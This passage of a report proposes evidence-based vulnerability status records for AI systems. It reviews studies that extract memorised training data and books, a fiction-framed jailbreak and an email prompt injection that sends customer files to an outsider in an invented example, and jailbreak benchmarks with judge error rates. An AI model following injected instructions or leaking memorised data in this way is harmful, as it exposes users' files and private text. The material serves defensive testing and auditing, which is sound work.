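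Training data is harder to deal with because nobody can find a recipe in a model's parameters and delete it as they would a line in a prompt. NVIDIA argues that the surrounding system should handle such leaks, and mentions query monitoring and *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect a result. The insurer could monitor its customers' queries, but the developer has to apply differential privacy during training for it to keep a record out of the parameters.

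### The chance of extracting a passage

Testers usually check for memorised text by giving the model the first half of a passage from its training data and seeing whether it continues with the second half. In most such tests, the model always outputs the most likely next *token* (a word or part of a word), so it gives the same answer every time and the passage counts as either memorised or not.

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows how the usual test can mislead. Pythia 12B failed the test on one passage because it ranked the correct token second at a single point, and its answer then drifted away from the original. But most chatbots choose their words partly at random. With a common setting for that randomness, the same model produced the correct 50-token continuation 16.2% of the time.

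The researchers therefore ask how likely the passage is to appear at least once in n attempts. If the chance in one attempt is p, the formula is the one for repeated attacks, 1 − (1 − p)^n. For the passage from Pythia, it gives:

| Attempts | Chance that the passage appears at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 6 | 65% |
| 10 | 83% |
| 17 | 95% |

A supplier relying on the usual test would have reported no extraction, even though an ordinary user would need about six attempts on average to extract the data.

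The tester can find p without running all these attempts, by multiplying together the probabilities that the model assigns to each correct token. This takes a single pass. If a model gives every correct token a 90% chance, the chance of getting 50 in a row is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Hayes and colleagues compared the calculation with 1,000 real attempts at each of 250 passages, and the results matched. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a toolkit for privacy audits, includes the same measure.

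The developer of the cooking assistant's model could use this method to estimate the chance that an attempt to extract the family recipe succeeds. If the chance is one in 100,000 per attempt, someone who tries 1,000 times has about a 1% chance of getting it. Hayes and colleagues suggest limiting requests per account to keep attackers below the number of attempts they would need. They deliberately do not recommend a threshold, because a risk that is acceptable for a common phrase may not be for a person's private details.

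No comparable calculation exists for a whole jailbreak technique, because nobody can list every harmful answer in advance. But the recipe result covers only one passage and one opening prompt, and a different prompt might work better. An outside auditor of a closed model may again lack the probabilities needed for this calculation.

The result also depends on how exact the copy has to be. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026), Llama 1 13B had a 14% chance of reproducing a passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly, but at least a 36% chance of reproducing it with small differences. For some other passages, the risk rose from zero to over 85%. A family's recipe has still leaked if one word is changed, so a supplier that counts only exact copies could report "no success observed" for data that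 is leaking regularly.

Measuring the risk that a model will output a near-copy of a passage takes a lot of computation because there are so many possible near-copies. Cooper and colleagues estimate that a reliable measurement by repeated sampling can take about 100,000 attempts for one passage. Their faster method takes about as much computation as 20 attempts, but it gives only a lower bound. The true risk may be higher, so the method can show that a passage is at risk but not that it is safe.

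### A blocked exploit and the data behind it

In the best-known extraction from a commercial product, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) recovered training data from GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* reports that the model appeared to reveal almost no training data in ordinary tests. A strange but simple prompt made it stop behaving like a chatbot and produce training data about 150 times as often. For $200, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 memorised examples, which they confirmed by matching the output against nine terabytes of internet text.

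The team told OpenAI on August 30, 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. By then the original prompt no longer worked in ChatGPT. 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* describes a reporter's attempt to repeat the attack, which ChatGPT refused. The Decoder tried the prompt on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API, which repeated a word without leaking anything, and through Microsoft's Azure cloud, which still produced random text. The Decoder could not confirm that this text was training data, but the result suggests that a status for ChatGPT would not have covered the same model on Azure.

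*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a blog post about the study, distinguishes between an exploit and the vulnerability behind it. The exploit was one prompt, which a supplier could block with a filter or a little extra training. The vulnerability was that the model had memorised a large amount of text and could be pushed out of its usual behaviour. The right status for ChatGPT would have been "known attack blocked", because blocking the prompt did not remove the memorised text.

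Attackers do not need that prompt to reach memorised text. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) recovered thousands of training examples with two attacks in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*. One of the attacks fine-tunes a commercial model until it goes back to continuing text. If OpenAI had published the status "fixed" in 2023, customers would probably have thought the memorised data was gone.

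### From short passages to whole books

The most detailed recent evidence comes from books, because researchers can compare a model's output with the published text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books. The researchers gave each model 50 tokens from a book, calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly, and repeated this at short intervals through the book. The table shows the share of two books that falls in passages the model would reproduce with at least the stated probability.

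| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |

The researchers also got Llama 3.1 70B to produce a nearly perfect copy of the whole Harry Potter book from its first few words. Most models had not memorised most of the books. Across a large collection of books that included these, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages. A supplier could truthfully quote that average, but it would be no use to an author whose book the model had memorised. A data-extraction status therefore has to identify the text it covers.

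These models had no chatbot training or filters. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial products that had both. They gave each model a short passage from the start of a book, using a jailbreak if necessary, and then repeatedly asked it to continue. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly. The figures below are for the first Harry Potter book.

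| Model | Jailbreak attempts needed | Share of the book extracted | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these results, because they used different settings for each and reported the most successful runs. Most of their experiments with other books extracted 10% or less. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the figures do not describe current products. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published after the models were trained, and the procedure failed on all four, as expected.

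The result for GPT-4.1 is the hardest to turn into a status. The model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, but it sometimes complied with an identical request later. The 4.0% figure therefore measures how far this procedure got before a refusal, and the model may have memorised much more of the book.

Liu and colleagues found stronger evidence that refusals can hide memorised text. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, then gave them summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. Afterwards, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, including unbroken stretches of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led models to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors.

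The 85–90% figure needs some care because the researchers combined 100 answers for each passage and counted matches as short as five words. In the experiments that tested models on authors outside the fine-tuning data, about three-quarters of the matched text came from stretches of five to nine words. But GPT-4o also reproduced long passages, and matches of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*. Fine-tuning on computer-written stories, which the models had probably never seen, produced almost no long copies. This suggests that the other fine-tuning brought back text the models had learned in their original training.

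Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the two closed models through interfaces their developers offered to customers. A developer's status for the standard model would not cover these altered copies, even though the developer's servers run them. Each copy's status would have to start again at "not tested".

Leaving a book out of the training data is the surest way to prevent its extraction, but the developer still has to look for other copies. Cooper and colleagues' 2025 study included Phi 4, which Microsoft had not trained on whole copyrighted books. The model could still reproduce a few passages from one such book, *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible, which the model had almost certainly learned from other sources. A developer could publish "attack path absent" for the unpublished family recipe if it could show that no copy had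 reached the training data, but showing this for Harry Potter would be much harder.

### The five statuses for each kind of attack

The table gives the grounds that would justify each of the evidence-based statuses.

| Status | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | Data extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success observed | A tester got an answer that breaks a stated rule | The system took the attacker's action or leaked data | The output matched protected data under a stated definition of a copy |
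| No success observed in the stated test | Adaptive attempts failed for a stated rule and kind of harm; usually the best status available | Adaptive attempts failed on a system that still has every part the attack needs | Attempts to extract a stated text failed; for training data, the developer can add a calculated probability |
| Known attack blocked | The reported prompts fail, often because of a new filter | The reported email or web page no longer works, but a reworded one might | The reported prompt fails, but the data is still in the model or its context |
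| Attack path absent | Rare: the product can only choose from approved replies | Often possible: something outside the model blocks a necessary input, data source or action | Possible for system prompts and user data if the model never receives the secret; for training data, only if no copy was in the training set |
| Not tested | Nobody has tried the technique on this model and these filters | Nobody has tried the attack since the deployer added a tool or data source | Nobody has searched for this text, or a customer has fine-tuned the model since the last test |

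## What would a published record contain, and how would it be used?

A status record for an AI system needs what an ordinary VEX statement contains, plus the testing that supports the status and the conditions under which the status would no longer apply. No existing format appears to have fields for all of this, so the example below adds the missing ones to OpenVEX.

Larkfield, an invented company, developed the insurer's model and also sells it as a ready-made customer-service assistant called Larkfield Desk. The assistant reads incoming email, searches customers' files and sends replies. Larkfield tests version 3.1 against a jailbreak, a prompt injection that arrives by email and an attempt to extract a page of a roofing manual from the training data. It then publishes this record.

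The fields that begin with `x_`, and everything inside them, are illustrations and not part of OpenVEX. A complete OpenVEX file would also need a line giving the format version.

```json
{
  "@id": "urn:example:larkfield:record-12",
  "author": "Larkfield",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-02T09:00:00Z",
  "version": 1,
  "x_configuration": {
    "model_snapshot": "lark-3-2026-10-01",
    "system_prompt": "default-7",
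    "filters": ["requests-12", "answers-9"],
    "tools": ["read_email", "search_files", "send_email"],
    "temperature": 0.7
  },
  "x_cancelled_by": ["new_model_snapshot", "changed_system_prompt",
    "changed_filter", "new_tool", "changed_temperature"],
  "statements": [
    {
      "vulnerability": {
        "name": "ATTACK-2026-044",
        "description": "A user disguises a request for a scam letter as fiction."
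      },
      "products": [{ "@id": "pkg:generic/larkfield-desk@3.1" }],
      "status": "under_investigation",
      "x_status": "no_success_in_stated_test",
      "x_test": {
        "success_means": "A usable letter asking for money or passwords",
        "attempts": 6000, "distinct_inputs": 1200, "successes": 0,
        "budget": "Two testers for ten days",
        "adaptive": true,
        "judge": "Language model; people read flagged answers",
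        "tester": "Larkfield security team",
        "date": "2026-10-20"
      },
      "x_expires": "2027-01-20"
    },
    {
      "vulnerability": {
        "name": "ATTACK-2026-031",
        "description": "An incoming email makes the assistant send customers' files to an outsider."
      },
      "products": [{ "@id": "pkg:generic/larkfield-desk@3.1" }],
      "status": "affected",
      "action_statement": "Stop the assistant sending email, or have an employee approve each message.",
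      "x_status": "success_observed",
      "x_test": {
        "success_means": "A customer's file reaches the testers' outside mailbox",
        "attempts": 2000, "distinct_inputs": 400, "successes": 9,
        "budget": "Two testers for five days",
        "adaptive": true,
        "judge": "Mail server log",
        "tester": "Larkfield security team",
        "date": "2026-10-22"
      }
    },
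    {
      "vulnerability": {
        "name": "ATTACK-2026-058",
        "description": "A user gets the assistant to recite page 12 of a named roofing manual."
      },
      "products": [{ "@id": "pkg:generic/larkfield-desk@3.1" }],
      "status": "under_investigation",
      "x_status": "known_attack_blocked",
      "x_test": {
        "success_means": "50 words in a row with at most 3 changed",
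        "attempts": 300, "distinct_inputs": 1, "successes": 0,
        "budget": "300 repeats of the reported prompt",
        "adaptive": false,
        "judge": "Text comparison",
        "tester": "Larkfield security team",
        "date": "2026-10-23"
      },
      "x_expires": "2027-01-23"
    }
  ]
}
```

| Field | Origin | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| `products` | OpenVEX | The product and its version |
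| `x_configuration` | Added | The model snapshot, system prompt, filters, tools and randomness setting (temperature) during the tests |
| `vulnerability` | OpenVEX | The named attack and a short description |
| `status` | OpenVEX | One of the four VEX statuses |
| `x_status` | Added | One of the five evidence-based statuses |
| `success_means` | Added | What the testers counted as a success |
| `attempts`, `distinct_inputs`, `successes` | Added | How many tries the testers made, how many different messages they used and how many tries worked |
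| `budget` | Added | The time or number of tries after which the testers stopped |
| `adaptive` | Added | Whether the testers changed the attack in response to the defence |
| `judge` | Added | Who or what decided whether each attempt had worked |
| `tester`, `date` | Added | Who ran the test, and when it ended |
| `x_expires` | Added | The date after which nobody should rely on the status without a new test |
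| `x_cancelled_by` | Added | Changes that end the status before that date |

`distinct_inputs` shows how many of the attempts were repeats. Larkfield's testers, for example, sent each of their 1,200 jailbreak messages five times. An auditor would need the test log to see the judge's error rates and the full breakdown by message.

The record has no justification because Larkfield does not claim "not affected" for any of the three attacks.

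### Why the record has two status fields

CISA allows only four values in `status`, so Larkfield cannot put "known attack blocked" there without breaking the format. A project that checks VEX files automatically, as FINOS does, might reject the whole file.

The example therefore uses "under investigation" as a fallback for programs that do not recognise `x_status`. This status describes a finished test poorly, but a tracker such as DefectDojo would keep the alert open, whereas "not affected" or "fixed" would close it.

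### Expiry and cancellation

CISA's list of VEX fields does not include an expiry date. Larkfield needs one for its two reassuring results because attackers may improve an attack, and a hosted model may change without anybody recording it. The three-month period is arbitrary and may be too long for a model that its developer updates often, since GPT-4's response to one jailbreak changed greatly between March and June 2023.

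The entry for the email attack has no expiry date. The passage of time alone does not stop an attack that worked in October from working, so the warning should stand until the configuration changes.

The cancelling events cover changes that somebody records. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* similarly treats the validity of a VEX assertion about ordinary software as dependent on runtime conditions and documented mitigations. If Larkfield replaces the model snapshot, all three statuses become "not tested". For the email attack, the new status isn't an improvement, because nobody has shown that the new snapshot resists it.

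### From publication to audit

Larkfield signs the file and publishes it where customers' software can fetch it. CISA requires a signature to cover the document's metadata and all its statements, so nobody can delete the failed email test or edit the configuration without invalidating the signature. Under VEX, the supplier chooses how to deliver the file.

**The deployer's tool checks for a match.** The insurer has built release 5.0 of its claims assistant on Larkfield Desk 3.1. The assistant's AIBOM lists the same model snapshot, filters, tools and temperature as Larkfield's record, but a different system prompt, because the insurer wrote its own. A changed prompt is one of the cancelling events, so the insurer cannot simply adopt Larkfield's statuses.

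Such mismatches will be common, since most businesses write their own system prompts. The insurer's tool would work better if it treated warnings differently from reassuring results. If it treated every mismatch as "not tested", it would discard the warning about email along with the two reassuring results.

| Developer's status | If the configuration matches | If the configuration differs |
|---|---|---|
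| Success observed | Success observed | Not tested, but the warning stands until the deployer tests the system or removes the attack path |
| No success observed in the stated test | The same, until it expires | Not tested |
| Known attack blocked | The same, until it expires | Not tested |
| Attack path absent | Attack path absent | Attack path absent, if the change did not open a path |
| Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

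**A written rule decides what happens.** The insurer's head of security has set rules for these attacks in advance, so nobody has to argue about them on the day:

- While the email attack is "success observed", or "not tested" after an earlier success, the assistant may not send email.
- While the jailbreak is "not tested", the assistant may stay online for ten working days, by which time the insurer must have run its own test.
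- While extraction of the roofing manual is "not tested", staff record the alert and take no further action.

A program can apply the first rule without understanding the attack. The email attack worked in just 9 of 2,000 attempts, but at that rate, an outsider who sent 100 such emails would have about a 36% chance of getting a customer's file. Someone who looked only at the success rate might have let the assistant continue.

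**The deployer publishes its own record.** The insurer's network team removes the assistant's email tool, sets the mail server to reject anything from the assistant's account and confirms that the assistant has no other way to send data out. The result is release 5.1, for which the insurer adds this statement:

```json
{
  "vulnerability": { "name": "ATTACK-2026-031" },
  "products": [{ "@id": "pkg:generic/claims-assistant@5.1" }],
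  "status": "not_affected",
  "impact_statement": "The assistant has no way to send data outside the company.",
  "status_notes": "Larkfield's record 12 reports a success on Larkfield Desk 3.1.",
  "x_status": "attack_path_absent",
  "x_justification": "outgoing_channel_absent",
  "x_checked": { "by": "Network team", "date": "2026-11-03" },
  "x_cancelled_by": ["new_tool", "changed_mail_rule", "new_internet_access"]
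}
```

Here the insurer can use VEX's own "not affected" status because the reason is structural, although none of the five justifications quite fits. The closest is `component_not_present`, but the model is the component that follows the hidden instructions, and it is still present. The insurer instead uses a written impact statement, which CISA permits. Some software may not accept a statement alone, since the documentation for both DefectDojo and FINOS treats a justification as required.

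The statement contains no test results, and a new model snapshot does not cancel it, because the status does not depend on how the model behaves.

VEX already allows for findings from customers. Chainguard's *What is OpenVex?* notes that users who investigate a vulnerability themselves can record the result in a VEX document and share it with the supplier. CISA's optional field for the author's role accepts "user" as well as "vendor".

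**The auditor checks both records**, starting with the signatures and authors. A well-formed file may not identify its author. In one of Chainguard's own examples, a single command produces a document stating `inline_mitigations_already_exist` for a vulnerability, with "Unknown Author" listed as the document's author.

She then compares the insurer's AIBOM with the running system. To test the insurer's claim, she tries to send a message from the assistant's account, confirms that the mail server rejects it, and looks for other outgoing channels. For Larkfield's jailbreak result, she would ask for the test log and rejudge a sample of the answers. The dates also matter because they show that the insurer stopped the assistant from sending email the day after Larkfield published its warning.

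### When the deployer's configuration changes the status

The insurer changed a developer's "success observed" status to "attack path absent" by removing a tool. A deployer's changes can also make a good status bad.

In December, the insurer's customers complain that the assistant refuses to discuss scam letters they have received. Larkfield's `requests-12` filter is the cause, so the insurer switches it off and releases version 5.2. The jailbreak status was already "not tested" because the system prompt was different. The insurer's testers try the fiction technique on the new release and get a usable scam letter in 7 of 400 attempts, so the insurer publishes the status "success observed".

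Larkfield's "no success observed in the stated test" is still correct for its own configuration, so neither company has to withdraw its record. CISA requires separate statements when a status is true of only some products. The insurer's customers should go by the insurer's record, because it describes the system they use. Larkfield would also want to see the insurer's result, since it suggests that Larkfield's own result depended largely on the filter.

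The insurer also needs a new statement about the email attack, because the old one covers only release 5.1. The old statement does not list a change to the filter among the events that cancel it, so the insurer can reissue it for 5.2 after confirming that the mail rule and tools are unchanged.

### Three ways to misuse a record

Readers may mistake a missing entry for evidence of safety. Suppose researchers publish Attack 2026-061 in late November, Larkfield's record does not mention it, and the insurer's screen shows no alert. VEX has no default status, so the missing entry does not show whether the attack works on the claims assistant. This mistake is easier to make with AI than with ordinary software, where a VEX file only filters a list that a scanner has already made, for example through the `vexctl filter` command that Chainguard describes. If no scanner has listed the jailbreaks that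 might work on the claims assistant, a VEX file has nothing to filter, and the screen stays empty.

The insurer's tool would have to start from a catalogue of named attacks and show "not tested" for any attack that has no entry in the record. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) lets an author label part of an inventory as complete, incomplete or unknown. Larkfield could also use a similar label to show whether its record covers every attack in a given catalogue.

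**Trusting an expired record.** In March 2027, the insurer moves to a new vulnerability tracker and imports Larkfield's record. Both reassuring results expired in January, but the tracker does not recognise `x_expires`. Ignoring unfamiliar fields is normal. For example, HeroDevs' *VEX Statements API* describes an extra object in the company's OpenVEX output and tells customers to "ignore unknown fields". Ignoring an optional note is harmless, but a tracker that ignores an expiry date treats a temporary status as permanent.

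In this case the alert stays open, because the tracker still reads "under investigation" in the standard field. If Larkfield had written "not affected" there, the tracker would have closed the alert and kept it closed. A supplier should therefore never put a reassuring value in a standard field if whether that value is valid depends on a field that older software will ignore.

The insurer's own "not affected" statement for the email attack carries some of this risk, because an older tracker would also ignore the events that cancel it. The insurer can reduce the risk by giving every configuration change a new release number, as it did with 5.1 and 5.2. Even an older tracker would then not apply the statement for 5.1 to a later release with email switched back on. A new number does not help if Larkfield changes the hosted model without telling anyone.

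**Copying a status to a changed system.** A travel company also buys Larkfield Desk 3.1 and fine-tunes the model on its old customer letters. It copies Larkfield's jailbreak entry into its own file and changes the product name. CISA requires anyone who detaches a statement to put it in a new document with the appropriate metadata, but the travel company copies only the statement. The copy therefore lacks `x_configuration`, the part at the top of the original file that described what Larkfield tested. Repeating the configuration inside each statement would make this mistake less likely, though it would lengthen the files.

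Version ranges can have the same effect without any copying. CycloneDX's *Vulnerability Exploitability* includes an example entry that marks a billing application as unaffected in every version from 2.0.0 up to, but not including, 5.0.0. If Larkfield used such a range, a test of one model snapshot would appear to cover later ones that nobody had tested. An entry based on testing should list the exact versions tested.

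### Which existing formats could carry the evidence

OpenVEX could carry the added fields as the example shows, if the receiving software tolerates them. Larkfield could also describe its tests in `status_notes`, a standard field for explaining how the author determined a status. A person could read that explanation, but a program could not reliably extract the number of attempts from it.

CycloneDX is stricter about new fields but has more places to put the information. CycloneDX's schema rejects fields that it does not define, and the status field accepts only its six existing values. Authors can attach extra information to a vulnerability as pairs of names and values, for example:

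```json
{ "name": "illustration:adaptive", "value": "true" }
```

This is valid, but another supplier might call the same thing "attacker adapts" or leave it out, so customers' tools would have no standard term to search for.

The inventory part of CycloneDX suits the configuration better. It has a component type for machine-learning models, with fields for a version and hashes, and it can describe configurations and outside services. The insurer could list Larkfield's hosted model as a service, even without a model file to hash.

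The most promising part of CycloneDX for test results is a section called "declarations". An author can use it to make a claim about whether something meets a requirement and attach evidence, counter-evidence and a level of confidence. Organisations can also define their own requirements. Larkfield could define one such as "no success against Attack 2026-044 in 6,000 adaptive attempts", claim to meet it and attach the log. The insurer could then attach its seven successes as counter-evidence, if it made clear that they came from a system without the filter. The section is meant for showing compliance with security standards, so using it for attack tests would need an agreed set of requirements.

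At present, a CycloneDX status can rest on very little evidence. In the billing example, the supplier claims that the application is not affected by the Log4j flaw because it performs "extensive input validation", and encourages customers to upgrade. The entry contains no test of that validation.

Model cards could hold some of the evidence. CycloneDX has a machine-readable version of them, and Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose that every card name the evaluation framework its maker used and include the results. That would work for Larkfield's general test results on its model, but less well for the email attack, because the attack depends on the tools around the model and the card could not describe every customer's filters and permissions. Larkfield could instead link each status record to the card.

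The AIBOM extensions in *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* add the state of the running environment and the evidence behind an advisory to CycloneDX and SPDX, another inventory format. They would help with cancellation because a tool that detected a new software component could cancel any status that depended on that component's absence. Somebody would still have to add fields for attempts, budgets and judges.

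| Information | OpenVEX | CycloneDX 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Product identifier; the rest needs an added field | Components, services and configurations in the inventory |
| Evidence-based status | Added field | Name-and-value pair |
| Test results | Prose in `status_notes`, or an added field | Evidence attached to a claim, or name-and-value pairs |
| Expiry and cancelling events | Added fields | Name-and-value pairs |

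Neither format would guarantee that its contents were true. Ecma International notes that its standard defines no way to verify that an inventory is accurate or complete, so a file could pass every automatic check and still list a test that never took place.

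## Could published statuses make systems comparable?

Suppose every test in every record really took place. The insurer is thinking of replacing Larkfield Desk with Brindle Desk, a rival product (also invented), and both suppliers publish records about the same named attacks. The insurer's head of security wants to compare the records and choose the safer product, but she can do that only if the two companies measured the same thing.

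### What has to match

| What must match | A difference that would spoil the comparison |
|---|---|
| Attack set | Larkfield's testers adapt their attacks, while Brindle's replay a public list |
| Goals | Larkfield's testers ask for scam letters, while Brindle's also count harmless questions about scams |
| Attempt budget | Larkfield's testers try each goal 100 times, while Brindle's try it once |
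| Judge | Larkfield's judge wants a usable letter, while Brindle's accepts any answer that isn't a refusal |
| System boundary | Larkfield tests the product with its filters, while Brindle tests the model alone |

The first condition is hard to meet with adaptive attacks, because testers send each system different messages. They can still use the same starting material, method and budget. With a fixed list, every system gets the same messages, but suppliers that have already trained their models on those messages have an advantage.

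Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare attack success rates to survival rates in a clinical trial. A trial's patients matter mainly as a sample of all patients, and a tester's attacks are likewise a sample of the attacks that might occur. The researchers set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. *Conceptual coherence* means that the two underlying quantities are worth comparing. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail this condition, however many patients it had. *Measurement validity* means that each test accurately measures what it is supposed to measure.

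The main example is a published comparison of two ways of jailbreaking the same Llama 2 model. One method scored 89% and the other 31%. But the first method collected 392 answers to each harmful request and was scored on the most promising one, while the second collected only one answer. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts would produce at least one success 98% of the time. The scores therefore don't show which method is better.

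Chouldechova and colleagues also found problems with goals. One study's list of 160 "harmful" requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. They judged that answering the list's ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case. A model that answered the other nine would look less safe, without good reason, than one that refused them.

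Using the same judge for both systems isn't enough either. In another of their examples, attacks succeed against two systems exactly half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers. It nevertheless reports 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes. These figures imply the following error rates:

| | Real successes that the judge recognises | Failures that it wrongly flags | Reported success rate |
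|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| System B | 90% | 30% | 60% |

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend publishing a judge's error rates separately for each system. They cite a study in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of answering for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake with other models.

None of this prevents a tester from reporting that an attack worked. The conditions matter only when somebody uses the results to rank systems.

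A ranking should also cover ordinary use, since a system that refuses everything would otherwise come first. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a test of safeguards against serious crimes and weapons, pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless one and reports how often the model refuses the harmless one. On December 1, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that rewards models for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones.

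### Why developers' own figures don't line up

Developers often publish a *system card* with a new model, describing how they tested it. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) found in *HELM Safety* that the safety results developers reported generally came from a narrow and idiosyncratic set of benchmarks. They cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers of leading models had used only 12.

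Two years later, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* criticises developers for still describing their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with its predecessor. Such a comparison can show that a model has improved, but not whether it is safer than a competitor's. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published by the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to compare safeguards across models and deployments.

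Differences in reporting can hide which system is safer, as these two invented system cards show.

| | Larkfield's card | Brindle's card |
|---|---|---|
| Headline result for prompt injection | 0.4% | 12% |
| What the percentage counts | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios in which at least one of 100 attempts succeeded |
| Attacks | A fixed list | Adaptive |
| System tested | The model with all its filters | The model alone |

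Brindle's figure of 12% is 30 times Larkfield's 0.4%, but Brindle counts scenarios in which an attack succeeds within 100 attempts, while Larkfield counts individual attempts. If every scenario carries a similar risk, Brindle's result means that about 0.13% of individual attempts succeed, a third of Larkfield's rate. On the same assumption, Larkfield's result would be about 33% if counted Brindle's way. Brindle also used harder attacks and tested without the filters.

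The opposite conclusion would hold if attacks succeed on every attempt in 12% of Brindle's scenarios and never in the rest, because then 12% of all attempts succeed. The buyer cannot tell which conclusion is right without a breakdown by scenario.

Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, suggests that organisations publish success rates for each family of attacks whenever they release a model. It also suggests that a person review any model whose results differ by more than 15 percentage points between two test regimes. These measures would expose some of the differences between cards, but developers would still have to agree on the attack families and the number of attempts.

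### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

Having one team run a common test on every system avoids many of these problems. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI did this in June and July 2026. The team assembled 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which an attacker could combine into more than 100 million jailbreaks. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500.

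The goals were 360 harmful requests, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers narrowed them down for each model and domain:

1. They tried each combination on eight requests and kept it if it worked on at least four.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests and again kept those that worked on at least half.
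3. They ran the remaining combinations on all 72 requests, and called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75%.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Estimated at more than $14,000 |
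| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Estimated at more than $14,000 |

The figures for the last two models are estimated minimums, not measured prices. The researchers are 95% confident that, if a universal jailbreak of this kind exists, an attacker using their method would have to spend at least that much to find it. The estimate depends partly on how many combinations they tried. If they had tried ten times as many without success, the minimum would have been about ten times as high, even with the same safeguards.

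The test used only static attacks. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because they take far more resources to run, but they note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The results are therefore least informative about Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that withstood the attacks. The test also used direct requests to the models with no tools connected, so it doesn't help with the insurer's email problem.

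The judge may have made some models look more resistant to attack than they are. On a sample labelled by people, it wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attacks as successful but missed 23.6% of successful ones. In biology it missed a third. If it missed a third of successful attacks for every biological jailbreak, one that always worked would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The miss rate can't have been that high for all of them, because the same method identified ten universal biological jailbreaks against the older Grok 4.3. But the judge's misses make it less reassuring that the random search found no such jailbreaks against any of the four models.

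Timm and colleagues report the judge's errors separately for each model, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend. But the labelled answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no successful jailbreaks, so how often the judge misses jailbreaks of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models is unknown.

FAR.AI's announcement says $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain. But the technical report counts a jailbreak as universal if it works in at least one domain, and random search found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

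Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published its *Minimal Standard for Safeguards*. It requires a model to have up-to-date safeguards that stop any known or easily found jailbreak of the tested kinds from reliably getting help with these weapons or cyberattacks. The standard is low because several developers already use the necessary defences. Failing it shows that a model has weaknesses its competitors have fixed, but a model can pass and still be insecure.

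### MLCommons and the resilience gap

MLCommons' Resilience Gap measures how far a system's share of acceptable answers falls under attack. For version 0.5 of the AILuminate jailbreak benchmark, Goel and colleagues tested 39 open-weight text models in October 2025. They compared answers to 1,200 prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard with answers to the same prompts disguised using known jailbreak tactics. The average share of acceptable answers fell from 79.9% to 60.1%, a gap of about 20 percentage points. All 39 models did worse under attack, and 35 received a lower grade.

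A small gap does not necessarily mean strong safeguards. Two of the 12 hazards show why:

| Hazard | Acceptable without attacks | Acceptable with attacks | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 59.3% | 52.9% | 6.4 |
| Hate | 88.9% | 63.2% | 25.7 |

Sexual content had the smallest gap of the 12 hazards between results with and without a jailbreak, but also the lowest share of acceptable answers under attack. The gap was small because the models already did badly without a jailbreak. A buyer who compared only gaps could therefore choose a system that gives fewer acceptable answers under attack.

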